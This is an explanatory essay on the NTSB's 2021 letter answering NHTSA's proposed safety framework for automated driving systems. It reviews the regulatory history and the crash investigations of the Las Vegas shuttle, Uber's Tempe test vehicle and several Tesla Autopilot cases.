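# The NTSB's 2021 comments on NHTSA's safety framework for automated driving systems

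## NHTSA's 2020 notice and its case for waiting to set standards

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving, at least under some conditions. In December 2020 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for vehicles sold in the United States, asked the public how it should oversee these systems. It argued that it was probably too early to write binding performance standards for them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, replied on 1 February 2021 in a letter signed by its chairman, Robert Sumwalt. The Board wanted compulsory safety assessments, standards for monitoring drivers, and limits on where automation could operate.

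The two agencies have different powers. NHTSA, part of the Department of Transportation, issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which set binding minimum levels of performance. It does not approve vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify their own products, and NHTSA buys some of them anonymously and tests them. It can order a recall when a vehicle fails a standard or when it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, even if no standard covers the faulty part. Most recalls are for defects. The NTSB describes itself as an independent agency that determines the probable cause of transportation accidents and issues recommendations to governments and industry. Other agencies may join its investigations, but the U.S. Code bars them from taking part in its decision about probable cause. The Board cannot make anyone, including NHTSA, adopt its recommendations.

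Regulators and engineers classify driving automation by the levels in J3016, a document from the engineering standards body SAE International. At Level 2, "partial driving automation", the car steers and controls its speed while a human constantly supervises it, as with Tesla's Autopilot. At Level 3, the system drives, but the human must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no human to keep it safe within its intended conditions, and a Level 5 system is not limited to particular conditions. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) applies the term ADS only to Levels 3 to 5. NHTSA used the 2018 edition but applied the term to the same levels, so its questions did not cover Level 2 systems such as Autopilot.

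Those intended conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD), which includes such things as road type, speed, weather and time of day. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the example of one feature for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. The two might share a level of automation but have almost nothing else in common, which makes it hard to write one test for both.

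NHTSA asked its questions in an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), published on 3 December. An agency issues an advance notice to get comments before drafting a rule. The notice is not binding, and the agency may drop the matter afterwards. To make law, NHTSA has to publish a proposed rule, take comments on it, and then issue a final rule. Its antilock brake requirement for heavy trucks took almost three years to go through these stages, even though Congress had ordered the agency to start: according to NHTSA's *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995), the advance notice came out in June 1992, the proposal in September 1993 and the final rule in March 1995. NHTSA (2020) had not yet decided whether a proposal was needed for automated driving, and it wanted the comments to help it decide. It set a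 deadline of 1 February 2021, which it later extended.

### The framework NHTSA had in mind

NHTSA's earlier notices on automation had mostly dealt with requirements written for human drivers, such as whether a vehicle that nobody can drive still needs mirrors. The 2020 notice addressed the competence of the driving system itself, which NHTSA divided into four core functions. Sensing collects information through cameras, radar, lidar and other sensors. Perception interprets that information, for example by telling a cyclist from a signpost. Planning chooses a path, and control follows it using the steering, propulsion and brakes. If a child runs out between parked cars, a collision can result if the sensors fail to register a shape, the software fails to classify it as a person or select the right response, or the brakes fail to carry out that response.

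NHTSA thought a safe system would need abilities beyond the four functions, such as detecting its own malfunctions and responding properly to police and fire crews.

The agency then distinguished two ways of checking all this. Engineering measures test how a finished vehicle performs on a track or in a simulator. One candidate from NHTSA's own research, the Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric, uses a snapshot of traffic to calculate whether a crash would follow if the automated vehicle made its best available moves while everyone around it made the worst.

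Process measures apply to the developer's work during design. They are meant to catch what a one-time test of a finished vehicle would miss, such as rare situations and wear over the vehicle's life. NHTSA discussed three existing industry standards:

- ISO 26262 deals with electrical and electronic faults. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle will meet the hazard, and how well a human driver could control the vehicle when the fault occurs. The rating sets how much design and analysis work the part requires. With nobody at the wheel, the human driver offers no help.
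- ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, because a sensor has limits or because people misuse the function in foreseeable ways. Its authors had mainly driver assistance in mind, at Levels 1 and 2.
- UL 4600, whose latest version was eight months old at the time of the notice, was the only one of these written primarily for automated driving. It asks the developer for a safety case: a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

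NHTSA's options for using such measures ranged from guidance, through consumer ratings and compulsory reporting, to new FMVSS. Any standard could apply on an "if-equipped" basis, meaning that manufacturers would not have to install automation but would have to meet the standard if they did. One possible standard was an obstacle course with dummy pedestrians and unpredictable events, though NHTSA conceded that no course could come close to the variety of real roads. Another would require that a vehicle be unable to drive itself outside its ODD, so that a system competent only below 30 mph would not engage above that speed. In a footnote, NHTSA added that even without such a standard, it might treat a vehicle's ability to operate outside its ODD as strong evidence of a safety defect.

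The notice closes with 25 questions, a few of which show NHTSA's doubts about setting standards. In question 8, the agency asked how it should determine "whether regulation is actually needed versus theoretically desirable". In question 9, it asked how it could "validate the appropriateness of its standards" if it wrote them before any ADS was widely available for testing.

### Why NHTSA wanted to wait

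Much of the agency's case is legal. Under the U.S. Code's *Standards* (2018), the section of the Safety Act that governs FMVSS, each standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and be "stated in objective terms". Courts have read the last phrase strictly. In the Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), carmakers challenged a rule that would in effect have required airbags, and part of the case concerned a crash-test dummy. NHTSA's specification allowed the dummy's neck to be very stiff, very flexible or anything in between, so two compliant dummies could produce different head readings in the same crash. The court struck out the dummy specification, holding that a compliance test must give identical results under exactly duplicated conditions and must depend on instruments, not on anyone's opinion.

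A stopping distance passes that test easily because it is measured in feet, but sound judgement at a busy junction has no such unit. NHTSA also could not use its usual method to find one. The agency normally identifies a problem from crash data, looks for a remedy, and then buys vehicles to try out a draft test. NHTSA argued that no mature ADS existed in 2020, so it had no meaningful road record from which to identify the problem and could not buy a system on which to try the test. The systems under development also differed so much in their sensors and their ODDs that a single series of tests might not suit them all, and a software update could change what a vehicle did years after its maker had certified it.

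Electronic stability control is an example of how NHTSA prefers to work. Manufacturers began developing it in the late 1980s. NHTSA studied real crashes, found a clear benefit and only then proposed to require it. By that time, 29 percent of model year 2006 vehicles had it.

NHTSA argued that setting a standard too early could do harm. The standard might measure the wrong thing, leading engineers to focus on passing the test while a more important weakness went unexamined. Buyers might take compliance as proof of safety. If the standard held back systems that would have prevented crashes caused by drunk, tired or distracted drivers, people would die unnecessarily. NHTSA also suggested that a "precautionary" standard "may, in fact, be prohibited by the Safety Act itself", because the information needed to satisfy the three statutory tests did not yet exist. In the meantime, it would rely on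 its recall power to deal with any unreasonable risk that appeared.

The part of this argument about test vehicles is hard to answer, but the legal part is weaker than it looks. In *Chrysler*, manufacturers argued that NHTSA could require only technology that was ready to install. The Sixth Circuit rejected that argument and held that the agency may issue standards that force the development of new technology, a holding NHTSA quoted in the notice. A standard is therefore not unlawful just because the technology is immature, though NHTSA would still need an objective test and a requirement that industry could meet. The recall power works best after a defect has appeared, and developers were already testing on public roads. The agency had counted testing projects, including planned and completed ones, in 40 states and the District of Columbia.

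### The truck brakes

NHTSA cited a 1970s standard for heavy vehicles with air brakes, No. 121, as evidence that a premature standard can do harm. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), the agency proposed in 1970 that a truck travelling at 60 mph should stop within 217 feet on a dry road, without leaving a 12-foot lane and without locking any wheel "more than momentarily". Most large trucks needed far more room. To comply, manufacturers had to fit much stronger front brakes. Because strong brakes lock wheels, they also had to fit antilock devices, small computers on each axle that briefly released the brake when a wheel began to lock. NHTSA delayed the start date several times, to 1975, and by 1976 had relaxed the stopping distance in stages to 293 feet.

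The antilock devices had worked on some cars and aircraft but failed in large numbers in mass-produced trucks. The haulage company Consolidated Freightways found 65 percent of them malfunctioning in a spot check of its trailers, and General Motors found 59 percent not working in another, though the court noted that these samples were small. Radio interference could make brakes fail without warning. Some drivers and fleet managers disconnected warning lights that would not stop flashing. When the antilock device failed, the powerful front brakes could pull a truck to one side or contribute to a jackknife, so a truck that met the standard might be more dangerous than an older one that did not.

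The Ninth Circuit accepted the standard's goals but found it "neither reasonable nor practicable at the time it was put into effect", and struck down the 60-mph stopping distances. The judges seem to have been troubled most by how little NHTSA had checked. The agency's lawyers admitted that it had done no compliance testing since the standard took effect more than a year earlier.

In 2020 NHTSA presented the episode as a lesson in the dangers of regulating before technology is ready, but it had taken a different view at the time. In November 1978 it told a trailer manufacturer that most of the standard remained in force and that it did not agree that antilock systems could reduce highway safety (Levin, 1978, *FMVSS Interpretation*).

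After the ruling removed the requirement, American manufacturers stopped developing antilock systems for heavy vehicles. One of them, A-C Sparkplug, went from making about 180,000 units a year before the ruling to about 500 by 1984. European firms continued, and by 1987 around 1.5 million trucks and tractors in Western Europe had the equipment. NHTSA judged the newer systems reliable after a two-year trial with 200 truck tractors, and it required them in 1995, satisfied that it had met the court's concerns. A hasty rule may have caused the lost years, but it is also possible that the American market had little interest in antilock systems without a rule, in which case waiting to regulate also delayed their adoption.

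The pattern of failure in the truck brakes carries over fairly well to driving software. Faults that nobody saw in prototypes appeared when many parts interacted in many vehicles under ordinary use, and driving software, which has far more ways to interact with its surroundings than a brake controller, is surely exposed to the same problem. But Standard No. 121 in effect compelled manufacturers to put an unproven device on every new truck it covered. An "if-equipped" standard would not require anyone to automate anything, and a company that could not meet it could go on selling conventional cars. It could still distort the design of the systems that reached the market, but that is a smaller danger than the one in *Paccar*. A duty to prepare a safety case or to report crashes would not dictate any hardware, so the truck brake failures give very little reason to oppose it.

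*Paccar* also helps a would-be regulator on the question of objectivity. The truckers complained that the friction of a test track changes with time and use. The Ninth Circuit found the friction test objective, because identical conditions would give identical results, but impracticable, because manufacturers could not be certain of reproducing those conditions. (NHTSA misread the decision in 1995, when it reported that the court had found the method not objective.) By the court's reasoning, a scripted encounter with a robotic pedestrian, scored by whether the car touches it, could probably count as objective. NHTSA's caution is better supported on the harder question of how much a pass would reveal about the thousands of unscripted encounters.

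### What NHTSA conceded, and what it relied on meanwhile

NHTSA wrote that "at some point, regulation of the ADS will likely be necessary", and it had already imposed obligations on some companies. In February 2020 it gave Nuro, a maker of small delivery vehicles with no room for people, a temporary exemption from some existing standards. Nuro could deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, at no more than 25 mph. In return it had to report crashes, file periodic reports and meet cybersecurity terms, and NHTSA could end the exemption if Nuro broke these conditions. Companies importing non-compliant test vehicles accepted similar terms, in some cases including reports of near misses. NHTSA had leverage over these companies because they needed its permission. A developer that fitted its system to a car that met every existing standard needed no exemption, so it took on no such duties.

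For everyone else the arrangement was voluntary, and NHTSA expected it to stay mainly voluntary for the foreseeable future. Its 2017 guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, had listed 12 safety elements for developers to consider and invited each company to publish a safety self-assessment on how it handled them. The assessments were meant to show the public each company's approach without giving away trade secrets, and to put some pressure on competitors to match it. In 2020 the agency added the AV TEST initiative, a series of meetings with states, local governments and developers, and a planned public website. The site would map road tests and show whatever dates, routes and numbers of vehicles companies chose to share.

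By June 2020, 23 developers and automakers had published self-assessments, and NHTSA called them a significant portion of the industry. In July, 66 companies held permits to test automated vehicles with safety drivers in California alone. Even if all 23 were among them, more than 40 companies could test on that state's roads without having published a self-assessment. The NTSB later emphasized that publication was voluntary.

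## The NTSB's letter and its case for minimum requirements first

In its letter of 1 February 2021, the NTSB (2021) drew on its own crash investigations to set out "key safety principles that underlie the questions" rather than answer NHTSA's 25 questions one by one. It mainly argued that before NHTSA designed a framework for future automated vehicles, NHTSA and the Department of Transportation "must act first to develop a strong safety foundation". By this the Board meant safeguards, protocols and minimum performance standards to protect people who already shared the road with automation.

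The agencies were partly discussing different vehicles. NHTSA wanted to know how to measure a finished ADS, while the NTSB was thinking of prototypes in ordinary traffic and privately owned, partly automated cars. The NTSB had investigated four crashes of Level 2 cars, three of them fatal, and two of more highly automated test vehicles: a shuttle in Las Vegas and an Uber SUV in Tempe, Arizona.

The letter covers eight issues:

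- collision avoidance technology, such as automatic emergency braking
- requirements for managing risk when companies test on public roads
- state oversight of testing
- monitoring of the driver's attention
- limits on operation outside the ODD
- NHTSA's enforcement against safety defects
- crash data recorders
- the New Car Assessment Program, NHTSA's five-star consumer ratings

The parts on driver attention, ODDs and defects mostly concern Level 2 systems, which NHTSA had left out of its questions. The argument about road testing relies on the crashes in Las Vegas and Tempe. In its notice, NHTSA had described developers as doing rigorous engineering and safety analysis before taking a prototype onto public roads, a view the NTSB called "probably unrealistic".

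### The shuttle in Las Vegas

On 8 November 2017, a small automated shuttle began carrying passengers around downtown Las Vegas, and a delivery truck reversed into it the same day. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB would normally ignore such a minor collision, but Kris Poland, its deputy director of highway safety, said the automation made this one worth examining, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Releases Results of Investigation Into Collision Between Self-Driving Shuttle* (2019).

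The French company Navya built the shuttle and Keolis North America operated it. It had no steering wheel or pedals, and the attendant on board could drive it only with a hand-held controller. The NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019) recounts that the sensors detected the truck at 45 metres and the shuttle stopped about 3 metres short of it, as designed. The attendant had pressed an emergency stop button, and he and the passengers waved at the truck driver, but the truck kept reversing. Its front tyre hit the shuttle 11 seconds after the shuttle stopped.

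A human driver would probably have used the horn or tried to back away. To do either, the attendant needed the controller, which Keolis kept in an enclosed space at one end of the passenger compartment.

Because the shuttle lacked ordinary controls, it did not meet the FMVSS, and Keolis needed NHTSA's permission to import it. Keolis told NHTSA that trained drivers would always be on board and able to take control if needed. NHTSA approved the import in September 2017, on conditions that included a report within 24 hours of any crash or near miss. After the collision, the attendant told investigators that manual mode was not meant for emergencies, which matched the policy Keolis described to them. This is hard to reconcile with what Keolis had told NHTSA. Nevada acted faster than NHTSA, issuing a testing licence five days after Keolis applied. On its application form, the state asked the applicant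 to affirm that the vehicle was safe.

The NTSB attributed the collision mainly to the truck driver, who had expected the shuttle to stop further back, and named the attendant's inability to take control as a contributing factor. Keolis then told attendants to take the controller out at the start of every trip.

### The death in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. One operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data.

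The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet ahead. Over the next few seconds, the software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, although its operators reported encountering them occasionally.

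With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, because a false alarm could otherwise make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator was supposed to act during that second, but the system did not alert her. After that second, the strongest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision, and the design did not permit hard braking just to make one less severe. The system then sounded a warning and began to plan a gradual slowdown.

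The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the SUV was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The SUV hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash.

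The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which could recognise pedestrians. Uber switched this off whenever its ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The factory braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations were the manufacturer's own and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research in Britain got broadly similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. After the crash Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking on.

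The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash but did not blame her alone. People are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per vehicle to one. Supervisors rarely looked at recordings from the cameras pointed at operators. The company had no safety plan or dedicated safety manager.

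Public oversight was also weak. Arizona placed no special conditions on companies that tested with a person in the vehicle, so Uber had filed no application. Investigators were told that state bodies had collected no safety information from developers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Uber broke no federal standard by disabling the Volvo's automatic braking, because none required it. The NTSB listed Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors, along with Uber's safety culture and the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs. It did not list NHTSA's inaction, though it criticised the agency at length elsewhere in the report.

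### Compulsory reports and official review

On 11 December 2019, the NTSB sent NHTSA two recommendations from its Tempe investigation (NTSB, 2019). In H-19-47, it asked NHTSA to demand a safety self-assessment from anyone who was trying out a developmental ADS on public roads or planned to do so. In H-19-48, it asked NHTSA to set up a process to evaluate those reports and decide whether they included appropriate safeguards, such as monitoring the operator.

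The NTSB was asking NHTSA to make its voluntary self-assessments mandatory and to review the ones companies submitted. It had found that the published self-assessments differed widely in subject and detail. NHTSA's guidance was also weak on driver disengagement, the problem that had mattered most in the Tempe crash. It only encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring the driver's engagement was "reasonable and appropriate".

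In a reply dated 6 March, NHTSA (2020) refused. It was "not aware of any consensus" among developers about how to evaluate such information from a safety perspective, and it considered voluntary disclosure the best and quickest way to promote transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider the recommendations when there was more agreement. NHTSA asked the NTSB to classify its response as acceptable, but by the time of the 2021 letter, the NTSB had classified it as unacceptable.

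The Board had the same complaint about AV TEST, NHTSA's voluntary website on road trials. A voluntary site could show only part of the testing in the country. NHTSA also did not evaluate the entries, so developers largely ignored the guidelines and submitted reports "generally devoid of technical and safety-relevant information". NHTSA answered in its *Summary of Comments* that the project was meant to give the public high-level information, so compulsory reporting and safety evaluation were outside its scope. That defence is rather circular, as NHTSA had chosen the scope. The agency also worried that stricter requirements would discourage companies from taking part. When a truckers' association later made a similar request, NHTSA replied that it could not make participation compulsory, according to Land Line's *NHTSA cannot require AV TEST Initiative participation, agency claims*.

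The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called the voluntary approach "highly effective" and pointed out that nearly 30 ADS developers had published self-assessments. That shows growing participation, but the NTSB's objections also covered what the assessments contained and whether anyone checked them.

### What the states could do

Traditionally, NHTSA regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. An automated test vehicle does not fit this division well because it may be unclear whether the computer or the person at the wheel is in control. With no federal requirements, states had begun to write their own. The NTSB found that 21 states had no rules on ADS testing in June 2019 and that the rules in the other 29 varied considerably.

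The NTSB compared Arizona with two stricter states. California required a permit and could ask for more documents before granting one. Pennsylvania, partly in response to the Tempe crash, had asked developers to describe how they trained operators and dealt with inattention. For testing above 25 mph, it called for either a second operator or extra training for a single operator. Its officials asked all six applicants for more documents or explanation before approving them. Applying was voluntary, but every developer testing in the state had applied, apparently because a permit signaled official approval.

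The Board therefore recommended that Arizona require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and that a group of experts review the application before the state issued a permit. It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state officials, to urge other states to do the same. By February 2021 the association had done enough for the NTSB to close that recommendation, but the Board was still waiting for Arizona to respond.

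State and federal review were supposed to work together. A state motor vehicle department may have nobody who can judge an ADS developer's safety plan, and an assessment from NHTSA would give states a common minimum to start from. Two of the developers that applied in Pennsylvania had already used their federal self-assessments in place of the state's risk plan.

### Reviewing without agreed metrics

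NHTSA's main argument for waiting was about performance standards. It has little bearing on H-19-47, because a requirement to submit a report sets no level of performance. NHTSA's 2020 reply raised a different objection, which has more force against H-19-48. If nobody agrees on how to judge a self-assessment, it is unclear what an official should do with one.

The Tempe crash suggests that an official could do a fair amount without a metric. Someone reviewing Uber's plans could have asked who was responsible for safety, how often anyone watched the recordings of operators, why one operator was now enough, whether the factory braking stayed on, and how the software handled people crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB conceded that a standard measure of how well an ADS perceives its surroundings would be difficult to develop, so it wanted a "holistic assessment" of all the safety areas. Pennsylvania's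 officials were already doing something like this.

A review of documents would have missed some of what went wrong. Uber could have written a respectable report, since it banned phones, trained operators for three weeks, had cameras in the vehicles, and had dismissed nine people for breaking the phone rule in the year before the crash. But it seldom checked on its operators. Las Vegas is a harder case for the NTSB, because NHTSA had required a description of the operation and approved it with conditions, yet the controller was still out of reach. Somebody would have had to board the shuttle to find that out. H-19-48 calls for "ongoing evaluation" of the reports, not inspection of the vehicles.

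Approval could also mislead the public. The NTSB's Tempe report raised the possibility that NHTSA would approve safety plans as well as evaluate them, which would be a large step for an agency that does not approve vehicles before sale. A reviewer can tell whether a company has a safety manager, but needs a metric to tell whether its software recognises cyclists reliably enough, and the public may not understand the difference between these checks. Compulsory figures can also cause problems. California made developers report how often their systems disengaged, and critics pointed out that a company could improve its figure by letting the system keep driving when a more cautious design would hand over to the operator.

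The case for compulsory reports seems stronger than NHTSA allowed. They would have cost little compared with developing an ADS, and they would have covered the companies that published nothing. They would also have put companies' promises on record. The NTSB could show that Keolis fell short of its assurance only because the import rules had required Keolis to give one. The case for official review is less certain. Review would probably have caught crude failures such as Uber's switch to a single operator with little supervision, but the NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured whether the states' review processes made testing safer.

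### Braking, data recorders and star ratings

The NTSB did want performance standards for one kind of equipment, collision avoidance systems, which were much more mature than ADSs. It had been calling for these systems since 1995. In 2021 it argued that forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had already proved effective, and that NHTSA should set minimum standards for them and require them on all new vehicles. These systems would back up an ADS just as they back up a human driver.

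NHTSA eventually did much of this for light vehicles. On 9 May 2024 it adopted FMVSS No. 127, which requires collision warning and automatic emergency braking, including braking for pedestrians, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025). Manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply, but in March 2026 the Department of Transportation told a federal appeals court that it was preparing a proposal to give them two more years, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026). A challenge to the standard is on hold in that court. The department's July agenda included changes to both the date and the test requirements, according to a summary by another law firm, Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026). A braking rule for heavy trucks, which NHTSA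 proposed in 2023, was still unfinished.

The NTSB's demand about data recorders came from its investigators' frustrations. Nearly all new light vehicles record some data in a crash, but federal rules called for only 15 items. In the recent crashes, the recorders did not show whether the automation was on or what it had detected, so investigators had to rely on the manufacturers for that information. The NTSB wanted standard data on the automation's status, available to itself and to NHTSA. NHTSA proposed a new rule on recorders in 2022, and the NTSB's page *Automated Vehicles Responses to Federal Notices and Requests for Comments* shows that the Board commented on it. The recommendation on automation data remains on NHTSA's list of open recommendations, an undated page whose newest entry is from January 2024.

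The Board's last demand concerned the star ratings, which NHTSA had suggested using to score how well an ADS drives. The Board wanted NHTSA to first test collision avoidance systems properly, at higher speeds and against obstacles that drivers commonly meet. It noted that NHTSA had made no such improvement since the Board asked for one in 2015. In June 2020, NHTSA (2020) said only that it might consider more braking tests after completing its research. In 2024, NHTSA announced that it would add pedestrian braking and three lane-keeping and blind-spot features to the ratings. In September 2025, it delayed these additions to the 2027 model year after carmakers complained that it had not published the pedestrian test procedures, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025).

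## The dispute over driver monitoring and operating limits

NHTSA had asked about Levels 3 to 5, but the NTSB believed that crashes of Level 2 cars were relevant to those systems too. A Level 3 car still needs someone ready to take over, and so does a prototype with a safety driver, as the Tempe crash involving an inattentive operator had shown. The NTSB also doubted that SAE's levels reflected how people used automation. Tesla had just released a trial version of what it called Full Self-Driving to some owners while classifying it as Level 2. The Board considered this to be testing of highly automated technology on public roads with little oversight. It complained that NHTSA "continues to wait for higher levels of automation" before setting minimum standards.

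A Level 4 taxi has nobody at the wheel, so the lessons about inattentive drivers have little relevance to it, but the lessons about where a system should be able to operate still apply.

### Why people supervise automation badly

At Level 2 the driver's main job changes from driving to monitoring, which decades of research in several industries have found people do poorly, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. The Board calls the result automation complacency. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report on two Ford crashes, describes how it develops. A driver finds that the car handles certain conditions well, such as a straight road with light traffic, and starts to trust it there. The driver's mind may then wander, or the driver may deliberately pick up a phone, and eventually the system encounters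 something it cannot recognise.

Better automation can make this worse. In one study the Board cites, drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with a newer system than with an older one from the same manufacturer. The newer system steered for longer without interruption.

NHTSA had hoped to address the problem partly by educating drivers. Many owners misunderstand their cars. In a survey covering three manufacturers, the share of owners comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent. But the NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in any of the Level 2 crashes it had investigated.

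A driver monitoring system tries to detect lapses of attention and alert the driver. Early versions sensed the slight turning force of hands on the steering wheel, which does not show where the driver is looking. Newer ones use a camera to track the eyes and head.

### From Williston to Delray Beach

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph on Autopilot. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. During the 37 minutes of the trip that Autopilot was on, it detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

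Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a truck crossing its path. In the owner's manual, Tesla advised using Autopilot on highways and limited-access roads, but this road had junctions and driveways. The software did not prevent the driver from using Autopilot there. The Board blamed the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's overreliance on automation, and named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor.

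In September 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA, in recommendation H-17-38, to develop a method of verifying that Level 2 systems have safeguards confining them to their ODD. The Board also asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to build in such safeguards and to monitor drivers better. NHTSA (2018) replied that it had "no current plans to develop a specific method" and would use its enforcement powers if it found a trend of safety defects or a system that did not perform as designed. Tesla had still not replied to the Board two years later, according to Fortune (2019). However, ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation* notes that Tesla had changed Autopilot after the crash to give hands-off-wheel warnings sooner and to adjust their timing to the type of road.

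On 1 March 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit a trailer crossing the highway from a farm's driveway. The car was travelling at 69 mph and the driver did not brake. As at Williston, the trailer sheared off the roof and the driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* gives much the same causes as for the Williston crash, but adds two contributing factors: Tesla's failure to limit where Autopilot worked, and NHTSA's failure to develop the verification method.

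Tesla told the NTSB that "ODD limits are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems", because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. This argument has some merit, since drivers already decide when to use ordinary cruise control, and at Level 2 they remain responsible for the car. But a driver can judge the weather and the traffic more easily than the weaknesses of the car's sensors. Tesla knew those weaknesses, and the driver at Williston may not have. The NTSB also pointed out that SAE's own definitions treat the ODD of a Level 2 system as limited. Tesla's manual had in effect described a limited ODD.

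The two crashes show that written advice did not stop drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, and that Tesla's changes after the first crash had not solved the problem. They cannot show whether Autopilot crashes more often than a human driver. In both cases, a truck driver pulled out in front of a car that had the right of way, and crashes of this kind also kill people in cars without Autopilot.

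The finding against NHTSA is harder to support. In H-17-38, the NTSB asked for a way to check safeguards, not for a rule requiring them, and the second crash came only 17 months later. NHTSA's rule on antilock brakes for trucks had taken almost three years, so even if the agency had started at once, it would probably not have had a binding requirement in force by March 2019. The case against Tesla is stronger because the company could change Autopilot with a software update and had already done so once.

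### Could NHTSA have checked the limits?

NHTSA gave a fuller answer in June 2020, which the NTSB did not quote in its letter. An ODD covers many conditions at once, Level 2 systems differed widely, and manufacturers could change them remotely after sale. NHTSA thought an objective and practicable standard covering all of this would be "extraordinarily challenging, if not impossible". It added that a car restricted to mapped roads might not engage its system on a test track, so testers could not safely check the system's other limits there. NHTSA's underlying view, which was close to Tesla's, was that driver assistance relies on an attentive driver to manage the conditions.

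These are good reasons not to attempt one method for every system and every condition. They are weaker reasons to reject a check on road type alone, the condition that mattered at Williston and Delray Beach. The NTSB argued that Level 2 cars could already determine their location and the type of road they were on. NHTSA had said that a standard for Level 2 might be impossible. Six months later, it suggested in its 2020 notice that a standard might stop an ADS from operating outside its ODD, but it did not explain why the test would be so much easier to write for more complicated vehicles.

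### Mountain View and the driver's attention

Limits on road type would not have prevented the crash in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018. A Tesla Model X was on a major highway, the sort of road Tesla recommended for Autopilot, when the system steered the car out of its lane and into the paved area before an exit ramp. The car hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver died. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, he was probably distracted by a game on his phone, and Tesla's ineffective monitoring had contributed to his complacency. Two months earlier, another Tesla had hit a fire truck in Culver City, California. Nobody died, but *Feds* (Iaconangelo, 2019) reported that the Board again found Autopilot's design partly responsible.

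After Mountain View the NTSB made four new recommendations to NHTSA. One concerned crash-avoidance tests for the star ratings, and the other three concerned Level 2 systems:

- H-20-2 asked it to evaluate whether Autopilot's limitations, foreseeable misuse and ability to run outside its ODD posed an unreasonable risk, and to make Tesla correct any defects.
- H-20-3 asked it to work with SAE International on performance standards for driver monitoring systems.
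- H-20-4 asked it to require systems meeting those standards in all new Level 2 passenger vehicles.

In June 2020 NHTSA replied that it had not determined that a defect investigation of Autopilot was warranted, and it asked the Board to close H-20-2. It was more receptive on driver monitoring, saying that it was doing research, had a representative liaising with two SAE committees, and would consider what to do once the work was complete.

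### Rules in advance or recalls afterwards

The main disagreement was over whether to set requirements before cars went on sale or to act when defects appeared. Enforcement has advantages for NHTSA. The agency does not need one test that suits every manufacturer, it can respond to what a particular system does on the road, and a recall reaches cars that people already own, whereas a new standard normally applies only to new cars.

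The NTSB called this approach "misguided" because it meant waiting for problems to occur. It also argued that NHTSA was not using the powers it had. NHTSA's 2016 enforcement guidance had warned that a system may pose an unreasonable risk if it lets drivers hand over control but does not adequately account for foreseeable inattention. It also described NHTSA's power to act on defects as a way to prevent serious injuries. By that reading, NHTSA could have acted on Autopilot's design without waiting for more deaths.

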